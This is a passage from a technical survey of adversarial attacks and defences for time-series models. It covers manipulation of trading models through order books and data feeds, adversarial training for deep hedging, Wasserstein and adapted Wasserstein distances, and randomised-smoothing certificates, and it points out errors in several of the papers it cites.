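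Dang-Nhu and colleagues set the target of each attack using the true future prices, which a real attacker would not know. They also justify a small norm by supposing that the attacker moves prices by buying and selling, but the norm does not measure how hard a change is for such a trader to make. A trader cannot change past prices, and moving the price of a heavily traded share by 1% takes far more money than moving the price of a rarely traded one by the same amount.

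### The capital behind an attack on the order book

An exchange's order book lists the offers to buy and sell a share at each price. Anyone with a trading account can alter it by placing an order, and the exchange sends the altered data to every model that uses the book. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2021) measures the size of such an alteration by the money needed to place the orders.

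Their models average the ten best buying and ten best selling prices, weighting each price by the number of shares wanted or offered at it. A model uses one minute of these averages (6,000 values) to predict whether the average will rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. Suppose buyers want 1,000 shares at $9.00 and sellers offer 1,000 at $9.02, so the average is $9.01. An attacker who offers to buy 500 more at $9.00 commits $4,500 and lowers the average to $9.008.

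The order stays in the book after the attacker places it, so a simulation has to carry it forward:

1. Add the attacker's shares to the snapshot in which the order arrives.
2. Add them to every later snapshot that still lists that price.
3. Remove them once any trade takes place at that price, on the assumption that the trade filled the order.

For the order of 500 shares, this could look as follows:

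| Snapshot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New shares ordered at $9.00 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trade at $9.00 | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Attacker's shares in the book | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

An ℓ2 distance on the book would count this order again in each snapshot where it appears, although the attacker commits the money only once. The simulation is differentiable, so the attack can use the gradient of the model's loss to adjust the orders, then round them to whole shares. But the simulation replays historical data, so other traders never react to the attacker.

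Goldblum and colleagues report three measures. Cost is the fall in the value of the attacker's cash and shares over the minute, excluding fees. Capital is the dollar value of all the orders placed. Relative size is the attacker's share of everything in the order book. The average cost was under $1 for every combination of company and model, because trades are rare on this timescale and prices rose about as much as they fell. Cost is negative when the attacker makes a profit, so it can't serve as a distance. The researchers capped capital at $100,000 instead.

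The optimised orders were compared with random orders that had a capital budget of over $2 million. The fair comparison for that figure is the capital behind the optimised attacks, which averaged $5,327 to $53,805, not their cost of less than a dollar. The changes in accuracy below are in percentage points.

| Company and model | Accuracy | Change, random orders | Change, optimised orders | Capital, optimised orders |
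|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7% | −0.3 | −18.0 | $26,808 |
| Ford, feed-forward network | 36.6% | −3.4 | −29.3 | $24,055 |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.4% | −0.9 | −14.6 | $10,340 |
| Nvidia, linear | 34.2% | +3.3 | −5.2 | $53,805 |
| Nvidia, feed-forward network | 35.7% | −1.3 | −8.1 | $49,556 |
| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.1% | −1.2 | −1.6 | $5,327 |

Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, so these models do only slightly better than chance. The optimised orders overturned 80% of the feed-forward network's correct predictions for Ford. Nvidia was harder to attack because its shares cost about $180 at the time, compared with $9 for Ford, and traded less, so adding even one share was a relatively large change. The capital figures are averages over successful attacks only, so the $5,327 for the LSTM (a recurrent network) on Nvidia covers just the 4% or so of correctly predicted inputs on which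 the attack worked.

These attacks use data from a whole minute to choose orders placed at its start. A more realistic attacker computes one pattern of orders in advance and uses it whatever the market does. One such pattern, built on the feed-forward network for Ford, added 0.8% to the book. It pushed that network to the attacker's chosen label on 36% of eligible inputs and the LSTM on 40%. The LSTM had looked the safest of the three models under direct attack, so it probably looked safe only because its gradients were hard for the attack to follow, as with BEAT. In another test, penalising the size of the pattern cut that size from 3.8% to 0.9% of the book, while the number of successes fell only from 157 to 123 out of 341.

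A limit on an attacker's capital does not account for legal risk. Some of the order patterns resemble spoofing, in which a trader fakes supply or demand with orders they often mean to cancel. The United States banned spoofing in 2010. Training under a capital limit also carries the same risk as with heatwaves in electricity forecasting, because a model that learns to ignore $100,000 of false orders may ignore $100,000 of genuine demand.

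### One alteration for every moment

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who tampers with a broker's data feed. Such an attacker doesn't need to place orders and mainly has to avoid detection. Prices change before the attacker can compute an alteration for them, so the attack again uses a single universal perturbation prepared in advance.

The three target models use 25 minutes of prices and trading volumes to predict whether the share will rise or fall over the next five minutes, and their predictions were right about two-thirds of the time. The researchers built each perturbation from 120 samples recorded over three days, limited its ℓ2 size, and tested it on data from the following six weeks. It changed the closing price by about 0.02% on average, or 3.6 cents on a $141 share.

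With the perturbation, the models predicted a rise for more than 92% of samples on average. The perturbation changed 40% to 44% of predictions, which implies that the models had predicted a rise for about half the samples without it. It therefore turned roughly 79% to 88% of the predicted falls into rises. Random noise of the same size changed 16% to 18% of predictions but hardly affected the overall share of rises.

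Whether a 0.02% alteration is small depends on the timescale. If a share's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1.6% and its movements are spread evenly over the 390 minutes of a trading day, its one-minute returns have a standard deviation of about 0.08%. The alteration is then a quarter of a typical one-minute move. A defender who sets the budget as a percentage of price should base it on returns at the same interval as the model's input data, since a limit that is negligible relative to daily returns may be large relative to one-minute returns.

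Perturbations built on one model worked about as well on the other two, where 93% to 95% of predictions for IBM and Apple shares became predictions of a rise. The three models shared the code that prepares their inputs, so this was an easy test for a black-box attack. The tests also used separate samples, whereas the windows in a live feed overlap, so adding the same pattern to every window would give each minute several conflicting prices.

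Nehemya and colleagues tried two defences and proposed a third:

- **Detection.** They trained two detectors on the very perturbation they had to find. One missed it, and the other raised many false alarms. Both got worse as the weeks passed.
- **Adversarial retraining.** With altered samples making up 40% of the retraining data, the share of predicted rises under attack fell from over 90% to around 70%. Accuracy on unaltered data fell from almost 70% to a little under 60%. Measured from a baseline of 50%, the retraining removed about half of the attack's effect and about half of the model's advantage over guessing.
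- **Comparing feeds.** A trader can buy the same data from several brokers and discard prices that disagree.

They conclude that adversarial retraining is unsuitable for trading, but their evidence is narrow because they retrained on one ready-made perturbation instead of searching for new ones as the model changed. Comparing feeds seems more promising, since it gives the defender something close to the original x. But it costs money, and brokers' data differ slightly for harmless reasons such as timing, so the trader still needs a tolerance. It also would not help against false orders, which appear in every feed because they are really in the book.

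### Attacks on the slope of a forecast

An attacker may care less about making a forecast wrong than about making it point upwards. In *Targeted Manipulation*, Luszczynski (2025) attacks a forecaster called N-HiTS, which reads 100 days of prices and predicts the next 20. The attack minimises

$$a\,e^{-b\,t\,m},$$

where m is the slope of the forecast, t is +1 for an upward attack and −1 for a downward one, and a and b are constants. One version takes the slope between the first and last predicted prices, and the other takes the slope of the line of best fit. Each price can move by at most 2% of the share's median price.

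| Upward attack | Average error | Slope between endpoints | Slope of best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.034 | 0.022 |
| I-FGSM, which maximises error | 3.38 | 0.035 | 0.024 |
| Endpoint attack | 2.26 | 0.068 | 0.028 |
| Best-fit attack | 2.49 | 0.054 | 0.050 |

The slopes are in dollars per day, averaged over the test companies. The endpoint attack doubled the slope between endpoints but raised the average forecast error by only 5%, so anyone who judged the attack by that error would barely notice it. Even at a limit of 0.5%, the attack raised that slope by 30%.

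Under this limit, the attacker can raise one day's price by 2% and lower the next day's by 2%, which produces a false return of about −4%, twice the change to either price. The limit also allows proportionally larger changes when the price is low. If a share climbs from $60 to $140 with a median of $100, the allowance of $2 is 3.3% of the price at the start and 1.4% at the end.

Luszczynski tested whether the altered prices were believable by training a small convolutional network to tell them from real ones. The network was right 52% of the time for the endpoint attack and 56% for the best-fit attack, where guessing would give 50%. No people judged the altered charts, and a detector that looked for reversals in daily returns might do better than this network.

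A second test used a generative network to produce whole price histories that make the forecaster predict wrongly. Across 2,000 samples of 99 days each, the generated daily returns had nearly the same spread as the real ones (a standard deviation of 1.48% compared with 1.63%) and similar skewness, but the detector still recognised the artificial histories 93% of the time. The generator kept producing the same shape, a large early rise followed by a steep drop, which standard deviation and skewness can't reveal because they don't depend on the order of the returns.

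The average daily return also differed, by 0.16 percentage points. This difference is hard to see in a histogram of returns, but over 99 days it compounds to a price about 14% lower. A distance between return distributions can therefore miss both a repeated pattern and a large error in the price level.

### From altered prices to altered markets

*Enhancing Stock Movement Prediction with Adversarial Training*, by Fuli Feng and colleagues (2019), presents an early defence for models that predict whether a share will rise or fall. The defence perturbs the model's latent features, the numbers the network computes from the prices, and trains the model to give the same answer. Limiting the perturbation in latent features avoids the problem of units, but the limit is hard to convert into cents or shares, and it is hard to tell whether any possible price history would produce the perturbed features.

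More recent defences concern hedging. A bank that sells a call option owes the buyer money if the share price is above an agreed level when the option expires, so the bank holds some of the shares and adjusts the number as the price moves. In deep hedging, a neural network trained on simulated price paths chooses how many shares to hold at each date. The danger is that the real market behaves differently from the simulated one, which can happen without an attacker.

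This calls for a different kind of distance. The distances so far compare two price paths, x and x̃. A market model is a probability law, which says how likely each path is, and two laws can differ even if each produces every path that the other does. The Wasserstein distance between laws pairs the paths of one with the paths of the other, averages the distance within the pairs, and uses the pairing with the lowest average. (The Wasserstein attack on heart recordings compared single series instead.)

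In *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, He, Sutter and Gonon (2025) alter N simulated paths within a shared budget:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}d(x_n,\tilde{x}_n)^p\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon,\qquad d(x,\tilde{x})=\max_t|x_t-\tilde{x}_t|$$

With four paths, p = 2 and ε = 1, the attacker can move every path by 1, or move one path by 2 and leave the other three unchanged. The attack moves the paths where the network is most sensitive further than the others. As p grows, the limit approaches the usual one, in which each path can move by at most ε.

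On a simulated market with changing volatility, an ordinary hedging network had a loss of 1.93 without an attack, 2.45 under attacks of size ε = 0.1 and 8.07 at ε = 0.5. In a separate test, a network trained against attacks of size 0.1 had losses of 1.98, 2.25 and 4.32, respectively. Its loss was slightly higher in the unaltered market but much lower under the strongest attack.

Adversarial training helped most when simulated paths were scarce. With 5,000 paths, it cut the average loss on new, unattacked paths from 6.21 to 2.86. With 100,000 paths, adversarial and ordinary training did about equally well. The best training budget fell from 0.5 to 0.005 over the same range. The budget makes up for too little data, so the bank should set it by how poorly the sample represents the market rather than by what an attacker could do.

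He and colleagues also tested the networks on real prices from 9 March 2020, at the start of the pandemic crash. They rescaled each company's price to start at 10, so that stock splits don't affect the raw distance. The "fixed" simulator used market parameters estimated from the previous 250 days, and the "varied" one drew them from the range seen since 2008. The figures are profits.

| Simulator and training | Apple | Amazon | Berkshire | Google | Microsoft |
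|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, ordinary | −2.261 | −0.981 | −2.086 | −1.275 | −4.341 |
| Fixed, adversarial | −0.579 | −0.291 | −0.127 | −0.459 | −0.564 |
| Varied, ordinary | −0.830 | −0.849 | −0.281 | 0.026 | −0.223 |
| Varied, adversarial | −0.739 | −0.860 | −0.294 | 0.199 | −0.144 |

Adversarial training clearly helped with the fixed simulator. With the varied one, it helped slightly for three companies and hurt slightly for two. Each figure comes from a single price path, so the small differences may be luck.

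Schneider, Looser and colleagues (2026) extend the method in *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets*. Their path distance gives each date t a weight κₜ and each variable i, such as price or volatility, a scale λᵢ:

$$d(x,\tilde{x})=\Big(\sum_i\big(\lambda_i\max_t\kappa_t|x_t^i-\tilde{x}_t^i|\big)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The adversary can also make bad paths more likely without altering them, within a separate budget. In a simulated market that had drifted since the training period, the average loss in the worst cases was 8.99 with ordinary training. Training against an adversary reduced this loss by 9.6% when the adversary could only change the probabilities, by 13.1% when it could only alter the paths, and by 19.2% when it could do both.

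In tests on models fitted to real prices of the same five companies, the combined training reduced risk in six of ten comparisons and matched ordinary training in three. The altered price paths mostly had larger daily swings than the originals but ended at about the same price. A limit on the largest price difference encourages these swings for the same reason that a limit on position lets a wrist shake. Such paths may be a useful test for a hedger, since real markets sometimes become more volatile.

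### What a trader knows at each date

The ordinary Wasserstein distance can call two markets nearly identical when one of them reveals the future. Backhoff-Veraguas, Bartl and colleagues (2019) show this in *Adapted Wasserstein Distances and Stability in Mathematical Finance* with an example like the following, in which each path is equally likely:

| Market | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 110 |
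| A | 100 | 90 |
| B | 100.01 | 110 |
| B | 99.99 | 90 |

If the two rising paths are paired with each other, and the two falling paths likewise, the paired prices differ by at most 0.01, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.01. But a trader in market B knows on day 1 what will happen next and can make 9.99 per share every time by buying at 100.01 or selling short at 99.99, while no strategy in market A makes money on average.

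The adapted Wasserstein distance allows pairings to use only what is known at each date. On day 1 in market A, nobody knows whether the price will rise, so the pairing can't use the later rise to match a path with the price of 100.01. Half of the pairs then end with one price at 110 and the other at 90. The largest difference within each pair averages about 10, a thousand times the ordinary distance.

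Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues use a version that compares the predictable trend and the unpredictable part of the price movements separately. They prove that if a hedge works in an assumed market, some hedge with the same cap on holdings works nearly as well in the true one:

$$\text{shortfall in the true market}\;\le\;\text{shortfall in the assumed market}+6(k+L)\cdot\mathcal{AW}$$

The shortfall is the average amount by which the hedge fails to cover the option, k is the most shares the trader may hold, and L limits how fast the option's payoff changes with the share price. With k = L = 1 and an adapted distance of 0.1, the shortfall grows by at most 1.2. If the trader keeps the original hedge instead of updating it, the bound has a further term and requires the hedge to vary smoothly with prices. The ordinary distance gives no comparable guarantee, because under it markets with large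 riskless profits can be arbitrarily close to a realistic one.

Both hedging defences use the ordinary distance. The adapted distance rules out some pairings that the ordinary distance allows, so it is never smaller. For the same path distance and budget, every perturbation within the adapted limit is therefore also within the ordinary limit, and a perfect defence under the ordinary limit would cover both. The defences are probably too cautious, however, because the attack uses the rest of the path to choose today's altered price. The network is therefore also trained for markets in which today's price gives misleading information about tomorrow's.

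Switching to the adapted distance would first require grouping similar prices together. Among 100,000 simulated paths, hardly any two have exactly the same price on the first day after the start, so without grouping, that price identifies the path and everything after it looks known in advance. *Adapted Wasserstein Distance for Credit Risk* (2026) applies the adapted distance to another hedging problem, but it compares market models and does not train a network against attacks.

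### Which distances have been part of a defence

The table covers the studies described above.

| Distance or limit | Used in an attack | Used in a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Price-relative ℓ2 norm | Yes | No |
| Capital behind the orders | Yes | No |
| Universal perturbation, about 0.02% of price | Yes | Detection and retraining, with poor results |
| 2% of the median price | Yes | Detection only |
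| Size of the change in latent features | In training | Adversarial training |
| Wasserstein, largest price change | Yes | Adversarial training |
| Wasserstein, weighted, with changed probabilities | In training | Adversarial training |
| Adapted Wasserstein | No | No, only bounds on hedging error |

Defences have been tested least with the limits that best match what a manipulator can do. *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of financial AI by Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), similarly notes that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks instead of under real operating conditions. A trading firm worried about false orders could start with the order-book simulation, keep searching for new universal patterns under a cap on capital throughout training, and check that the model still responds to large genuine orders.

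## Training a defence and proving guarantees under the chosen distance

The attacks used in adversarial training usually project x̃ back onto the perturbation set after each step. Projection clips the change in each value to at most ε in size under an ℓ∞ limit, and scales the whole change down to length ε, if it is longer, under an ℓ2 limit. Many of the distances in the earlier sections have no such formula. Under DTW, for example, the best alignment can change as x̃ moves back towards x, so finding the nearest permitted series requires a separate search.

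### Training without projection

One solution is to replace the limit with a penalty, so that the attack maximises

$$L(\theta,\tilde{x},y)-\lambda\,d(x,\tilde{x}).$$

This needs only the gradient of d, but a single λ doesn't correspond to a single budget ε. If d is squared distance and the loss rises by g for each unit that x̃ moves, then moving by s raises the loss by gs and the penalty by λs², so the attack stops at s = g/(2λ). If the loss rises twice as fast on one recording as on another, the attack moves that recording twice as far. The defender should therefore log how far the attack moves each recording during training and compare those distances with the intended ε.

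A defender can also limit a simpler score that never falls below d. In DTW-AR, Belkhouja and colleagues use the distance along one fixed alignment. Each alignment covers only part of the DTW set, so training has to use many of them. Training only on altered series made with DTW-AR's reward for Euclidean distance gave the worst defence, because none of those series were close to the original. Training only on series made without the reward left the network open to some DTW-AR attacks. Training on a mix of both kinds worked best.

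Sampling, as in BEAT, is a third option and needs no projection either.

### RO-TS and the global alignment kernel

To avoid the jumps in DTW's gradient when the best alignment switches, Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, use the global alignment kernel, which adds up a contribution from every alignment π:

$$k(x,\tilde{x})=\sum_{\pi}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d_\pi(x,\tilde{x})}{\nu}\Big),\qquad D(x,\tilde{x})=-\nu\log k(x,\tilde{x})$$

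Here d_π is the sum of the differences along π, and ν controls how quickly an alignment's contribution falls as that sum grows. Two series of two samples have three alignments, which makes the calculation short:

| Pair | Sums along the three alignments | DTW | D with ν = 1 | D with ν = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) and (0, 1) | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| (0, 1) and (0, 0) | 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.93 |

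As ν shrinks, D approaches DTW. With a larger ν, D can be negative even for identical series, so it is not strictly a distance. This is not a problem in training, where only changes in D matter.

D is at most ν·log N below DTW, where N is the number of alignments. But N is huge, about 10⁷² for a series of 97 samples. Belkhouja and colleagues set ν from typical differences in the training data, and with ν that large, the many mediocre alignments outweigh the few good ones. So in their experiments, D probably behaves more like an average over alignments than like DTW.

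Their training method, RO-TS, puts the kernel into the penalty. With aᵢ for the change to the training series xᵢ, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\max_{a_1,\dots,a_n}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[L(\theta,x_i+a_i,y_i)+\lambda\log k(x_i,x_i+a_i)\Big].$$

The log term falls as the altered series moves away, so it acts as the distance penalty. Each aᵢ starts at zero, and training repeats three updates:

1. Draw a batch of 10 to 25 series and adjust θ to lower the loss on their current altered versions.
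2. For each series in the batch, draw some alignments at random, add up their contributions to the kernel, and mix the result into a running average ωᵢ.
3. Move aᵢ one step in the direction that raises the loss minus the penalty, using ωᵢ in place of the exact kernel.

The running average is used because the gradient of log k has k in its denominator. If two equally likely samples estimate k as 1 and 3, their average is the correct value of 2, but their reciprocals average 2/3 instead of 1/2. Averaging over many iterations steadies the estimate of k, which reduces this error.

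RO-TS also keeps each aᵢ between visits, whereas ordinary adversarial training starts a new attack each time. This saves computation, but each visit adds only one step. With 500 training series, batches of 25 and the paper's maximum of 500 iterations, each series gets about 25 steps in total.

The exact kernel requires a table of T² entries for each channel, while a sampled alignment has fewer than 2T matches. For the longest series tested, with 144 samples, the table has 20,736 entries and an alignment has at most 287 matches. Drawing more than about 72 alignments would take more work than computing the kernel exactly. Belkhouja and colleagues write that they used 15% of all alignments. This cannot be literally true, because even their shortest series, with 30 samples, have about 10²¹ possible alignments. The 15% presumably refers to a smaller pool of alignments drawn in advance.

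They also prove that the number of iterations grows roughly with 1/ε², where ε is now the remaining error, so halving the error takes about four times as many iterations. The proof assumes that the loss has no poor solutions where training could get stuck, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network. In practice, training settled within about 150 iterations on most datasets.

Belkhouja and colleagues measured accuracy on nine datasets under two norm-based attacks and under random noise. Their graphs show that RO-TS did better than ordinary adversarial training in most cases. The most useful comparison keeps the training method and replaces the kernel with ℓ2, the kind of test that BEAT lacks. The kernel was clearly better on ECG5000, ERing and RacketSports, and about equal to ℓ2 on SyntheticControl and ArticularyWR. This is decent evidence that the distance itself helped, but the same λ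 can produce changes of very different sizes under the two distances, so some of the gain may come from stronger or weaker training. The experiments included no attack designed to find misleading inputs that are close under the kernel, so they don't measure robustness under the distance that RO-TS trains on.

### Training against several distances

A defender who expects both noise and delays may want protection under two distances. How well the defence appears to work depends on the measure of success. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on a different 20% of inputs. The average error is 20%, but an attacker who can choose between the attacks succeeds on 40%. Researchers call accuracy against that attacker "union accuracy", because the attacker can use any input in the union of the perturbation sets.

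Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, introduced two training strategies. The "max" strategy runs every attack on each input and trains on the result with the highest loss, while "avg" trains on all the results. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) also describes a variant that needs less computation and picks one attack at random each time. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports that max and avg can settle on unexpected compromises between the distances, and instead combines the distances in a single attack. At each step, this attack can compare the best move under each distance and take the one that raises the loss most.

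Some pairs of distances conflict whatever the training method. Tramèr and Boneh prove this with an artificial dataset in which the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label. There are also many weak features, each of which is mostly noise but averages slightly above zero for one label and slightly below for the other. With 10,000 weak features that average ±0.02 and have a standard deviation of 1, their sum alone gives the right label 97.7% of the time. Two attackers have different powers:

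- An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.04 can shift all the weak features to the opposite label's averages but can't reverse the strong feature.
- An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature but can't shift all the weak ones, which would take a budget of 400.

Suppose that after an attack, the strong feature indicates +1 and the weak features indicate −1. The input could be a +1 altered by the ℓ∞ attacker or a −1 altered by the ℓ1 attacker. Both cases produce the same distribution of inputs, so no model can tell them apart, and every model's average error across the two attacks is at least 50%. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ noise combined with small rotations and shifts.

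Results on real images are less extreme. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, training against several kinds of change at once usually added 5–10% to the error, compared with training against each kind alone. The exception was training against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together on MNIST, which left an accuracy of only 52% under attacks that don't use gradients. Training had made the model's gradients less useful to the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks it used, instead of making the model resistant to them.

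*RAMP* (2024) finds that worst-case training (max) gives good union accuracy but loses accuracy on unaltered images, while average-case training (avg) gives good accuracy on unaltered images but lower union accuracy. A defender facing a deliberate attacker should prefer worst-case training, since the attacker will choose the type of alteration the model handles worst.

A model with good union accuracy may still be vulnerable to an attacker who uses half of each budget on the same input. Tramèr and Boneh prove that combining two ℓp changes in this way gives the attacker no advantage against a linear model, but that combining ℓ∞ noise with rotations and shifts can. They found the same pattern in neural networks. For a sequence, a comparable attack would combine a small delay with a little noise, so a defender who trains on delays and noise separately should also test them together.

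### Learning the perturbation set from data

When no formula describes the harmless changes, a defender can learn them from examples. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, trained a generative network on pairs of images that show the same thing, for example under different lighting. The network g takes an original and a short list of numbers z and produces an altered version. The perturbation set is then

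$$\{\,g(x,z):\|z\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

Projection is easy again, because the attack only has to shorten z. The defender needs many pairs of inputs that differ in the relevant way and still share a label. For heart monitors, these could be repeat recordings from the same patient with the same diagnosis. But the set covers only the kinds of change that appear in the pairs, and ordinary repeat recordings contain no attacks. Any mistakes the generator makes also become part of the set.

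Perceptual adversarial training, from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), instead limits a version of LPIPS. It needs no pairs, but it needs a network whose features reflect what people notice. For photographs, researchers can check this against large collections of human similarity judgements. For ECGs or joint positions, a defender would first have to collect such judgements from clinicians or viewers. Without them, a learned distance may simply reflect the features some classifier relies on.

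### The ℓ2 radius from randomised smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee against an attack that nobody has tried, whereas a certificate does. For randomised smoothing with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, Cohen and colleagues proved that the label stays the same within an ℓ2 radius of

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the two leading labels. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.5, the leading label gets 90% of the votes and one rival gets the rest, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. On a series of 166 samples, this covers a change of 0.64 to one sample or about 0.05 to every sample.

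The number of noisy copies also limits the radius. Even if 1,000 copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that at least 99.3% of all possible noisy copies would get it. The radius can then be at most 2.46σ, or 1.23 at σ = 0.5.

### Self-ensembles on time series

A smoothed classifier can certify a larger radius if its base classifier's predictions vary less under noise. Averaging several networks helps, but each one has to be trained. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, get a similar effect from one network. During training they blank out a random 10% of each noisy series, either as scattered samples or as continuous gaps. To certify a series, they apply five fixed patterns of gaps to each noisy copy and average the network's outputs into one vote. Because the patterns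 are the same for every input, the network and its five patterns together form a single classifier, and the smoothing proof still applies.

Averaging m outputs multiplies the variance by (1 + ζ(m − 1))/m, where ζ is the correlation between outputs. With five outputs and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by 40%. This raises the vote share of whichever label is ahead on average, whether or not it is correct.

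The table gives the average certified radius, with accuracy in brackets, for a convolutional network at σ = 0.4.

| Dataset | One network | Five networks | One network, scattered gaps | One network, continuous gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | 0.243 (59.5%) | 0.361 (61.7%) | 0.532 (58.5%) | 0.540 (60.4%) |
| CricketX | 0.814 (83.1%) | 0.862 (84.6%) | 0.862 (84.4%) | 0.874 (81.5%) |
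| SyntheticControl | 0.902 (99.7%) | 0.912 (99.7%) | 0.808 (84.0%) | 0.776 (91.0%) |

On ChlorineConcentration, the self-ensemble more than doubled the radius and took about a fifth as long to train as five networks. An ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 succeeded 79% of the time against one smoothed network and 47% of the time against the self-ensemble with scattered gaps. On CricketX, the self-ensemble hardly changed the attack's success rate, and on SyntheticControl it reduced both the radius and the accuracy. Dong and colleagues found that it worked poorly with recurrent networks, since a missing value can disrupt every later step.

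The published radii look too large for the stated procedure. Dong and colleagues use an older, looser formula (the one TSA-STAT adapts), which gives 0.52 where Cohen's gives 0.64. With 1,000 unanimous votes at 99.9% confidence, the largest radius it can give is about 2.0σ, but several of their averages are close to 2.5σ, such as 0.248 at σ = 0.1 on the CBF dataset. They may have used more copies or a lower confidence level than they state, so the comparisons between methods are safer to use than the radii themselves.

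A large average radius can also come from a model whose output barely depends on its input. At σ = 1.6 on ChlorineConcentration, the average radius rose to around 3, but all twelve combinations of network and method had accuracies between 53.7% and 55.1%. Such similar accuracies suggest that the models were giving nearly every recording the most common label. A label that never changes is stable under any alteration but useless, so a certified radius needs to be read together with accuracy.

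### Why an ℓ2 certificate doesn't cover a DTW set

Moving the heartbeat in (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) one sample earlier gives a distance of 0 under DTW but 1.41 under ℓ2, so an ℓ2 certificate with a radius of 1 doesn't cover the change. If the beat is ten times as high, the ℓ2 distance becomes 14.1 and the DTW distance is still 0. So no single ℓ2 radius covers the DTW set for every recording, even with a DTW budget of zero. A DTW certificate does cover the ℓ2 ball of the same radius if both distances use squared differences and a final square root, because DTW is then never larger than ℓ2.

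Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, present what they describe as the first DTW certificate, for detectors that give each window of sensor readings an anomaly score and raise an alarm above a threshold. Their method has three stages:

1. Add noise to 1,000 copies of the window, score each copy and use the median score.
2. Find the ℓ2 radius r within which the median must stay on the same side of the threshold. At σ = 0.5, for example, a change of size 0.5 can't push the median below the original 15.9th percentile. If that percentile is above the threshold, the alarm is certain to stay on.
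3. Convert r into a DTW radius e.

The third stage needs a lower bound on DTW, not an upper bound like DTW-AR's, because a proof must cover every series in the DTW set. If the lower bound is at least e for every series outside the ℓ2 ball, then every series with a DTW distance below e is inside the ball, where the smoothing guarantee applies.

Liu and colleagues use the Keogh bound, which is quick to compute. It assumes a warping window of w readings. At each moment, a band runs from the original's lowest reading to its highest within w steps. The bound is the ℓ2 norm of the amounts by which x̃ falls outside this band.

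An altered series can move within the band without adding to the bound. Let Δᵢ be the largest such move at moment i, and let R now be the ℓ2 length of all these moves together. For the five-sample heartbeat with w = 1, the moves are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0, so R = √3 ≈ 1.73. An ℓ2 radius of 1.73 or less gives no DTW guarantee at all. For a larger radius, the paper's formula is

$$e=\sqrt{M^2+r^2-R^2}-M,\qquad M=\max_i\Delta_i.$$

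With r = 2, this gives 0.41, but the correct value from the Keogh bound is r − R = 0.27. The proof wrongly assumes that the bound is smallest when x̃ leaves the band at a single moment. The bound is smaller when x̃ leaves the band by a little at every moment where Δᵢ is positive.

This error can make the stated guarantee false. For 50 readings that alternate between 0 and 1, with w = 1 and r = 7.7, the formula gives a DTW radius of 2.21. Swapping the highs and lows and overshooting each by 0.1 produces a series that is only 1.71 away under DTW but 7.78 away under ℓ2, which is outside the ball that smoothing protects. For windows of 50 readings, the published formula can overstate the radius that the Keogh bound supports by a factor of up to about seven. The corrected radius, r − R, is positive in exactly the same cases, so the method still gives guarantees in those cases, but with smaller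 radii.

### The certified radii beside natural variation

The table shows some of the published results at σ = 0.5, with windows of 50 readings and w = 4. The radii come from the uncorrected formula, so the true radii are probably smaller.

| Data and detector | F1 before smoothing | F1 after smoothing | Windows with a radius above 0 | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCR-1, TimesNet | 0.886 | 0.845 | 25% | 0.011 |
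| SMAP, COUTA | 0.794 | 0.961 | 51% | 0.037 |
| Computer servers, COUTA | 0.675 | 0.624 | 78% | 0.083 |
| Water, DeepSVDDTS | 0.512 | 0.513 | 99% | 0.189 |
| Card payments, COUTA | 0.192 | 0.003 | 99.9% | 0.232 |
| UCR-1, DeepSVDDTS | 0.813 | 0.984 | 75% | 0.351 |

The card-payments detector has one of the larger mean radii and detects almost nothing, much like the classifiers that give every input the same label. The paper also lists maximum radii of about 2.3, although 1,000 copies at σ = 0.5 can prove a radius of at most 1.23.

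Liu and colleagues don't compare the radii with natural variation, but a rough comparison is possible for the server data. Each window has 50 readings in 25 channels, or 1,250 numbers. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number puts the altered window at an ℓ2 distance of about 0.35 from the original, about four times the mean radius of 0.083. Warping would probably remove only part of that distance, because the channels share one alignment. Small measurement errors could therefore take a typical window outside its certified set.

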